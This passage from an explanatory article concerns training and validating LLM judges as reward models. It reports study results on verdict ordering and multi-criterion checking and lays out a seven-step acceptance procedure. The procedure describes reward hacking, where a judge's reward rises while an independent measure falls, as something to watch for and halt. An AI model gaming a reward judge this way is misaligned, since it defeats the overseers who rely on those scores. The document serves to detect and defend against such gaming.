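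Giving the verdict before the reasons worked best in 12 of the study's 16 settings, including all eight with the 3B judge. This seems to contradict the JudgeLRM results, in which the judge that reasoned first did better. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's faulty reasons can mislead its own verdict. Their judges also checked one criterion at a time, which takes less reasoning than comparing two whole responses. A builder can easily test both orders before collecting supervised data.

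Checking all the criteria in one call saved computation but generally made judgments worse. With the 3B judge and science questions, the share of uniform groups rose from 4.7% to 25.3% for one trained model and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. The 3B judge also marked more criteria as met, especially those early in the list.

The study also tested judges without using their scores to train another model. A model wrote several answers, the judge picked one, and gpt-oss-120b graded it. The average gain over a single answer was 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 with 40. This is a convenient early test, but a judge can pass it and still fail as a reward, because choosing among 40 ordinary answers tests the judge far less severely than a thousand updates aimed at raising its scores.

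### An acceptance procedure for a new judge

1. Collect about 1,000 held-out pairs with new questions, recent responses and a range of difficulty. Include at least one subject and one format that neither training stage covered.
2. Run the untrained model, the supervised checkpoint, an RL-only judge if there is one, and the final judge. Judge every pair in both orders and repeat a sample three times. Count unreadable verdicts as errors, and send the judge back if they exceed 1%.
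3. Take 100 correct verdicts and compare their reasons with reasons that people wrote without seeing the judge's output. Do the same for the teacher's traces.
4. If the judge will supply rewards, have the model that will be trained write eight responses to each of a few hundred prompts. Measure the tie rate, and check that the responses the judge picks really are better than average.
5. Run a short trial of the training. At every checkpoint, plot the judge's reward beside a measure from outside its lineage, such as a program, human ratings or a judge with a different teacher. Stop if the judge's reward rises while the other measure falls.
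6. Read outputs from the trial even if both measures rise, especially after a sudden jump. If none of 100 randomly chosen outputs shows a fault, the true rate could still be about 3%.
7. Continue these checks through the full run, since the sharp rise in the Meta and Yale experiment came only after 700 steps or more. Repeat the first two steps whenever the judge has to evaluate a new generation of models.
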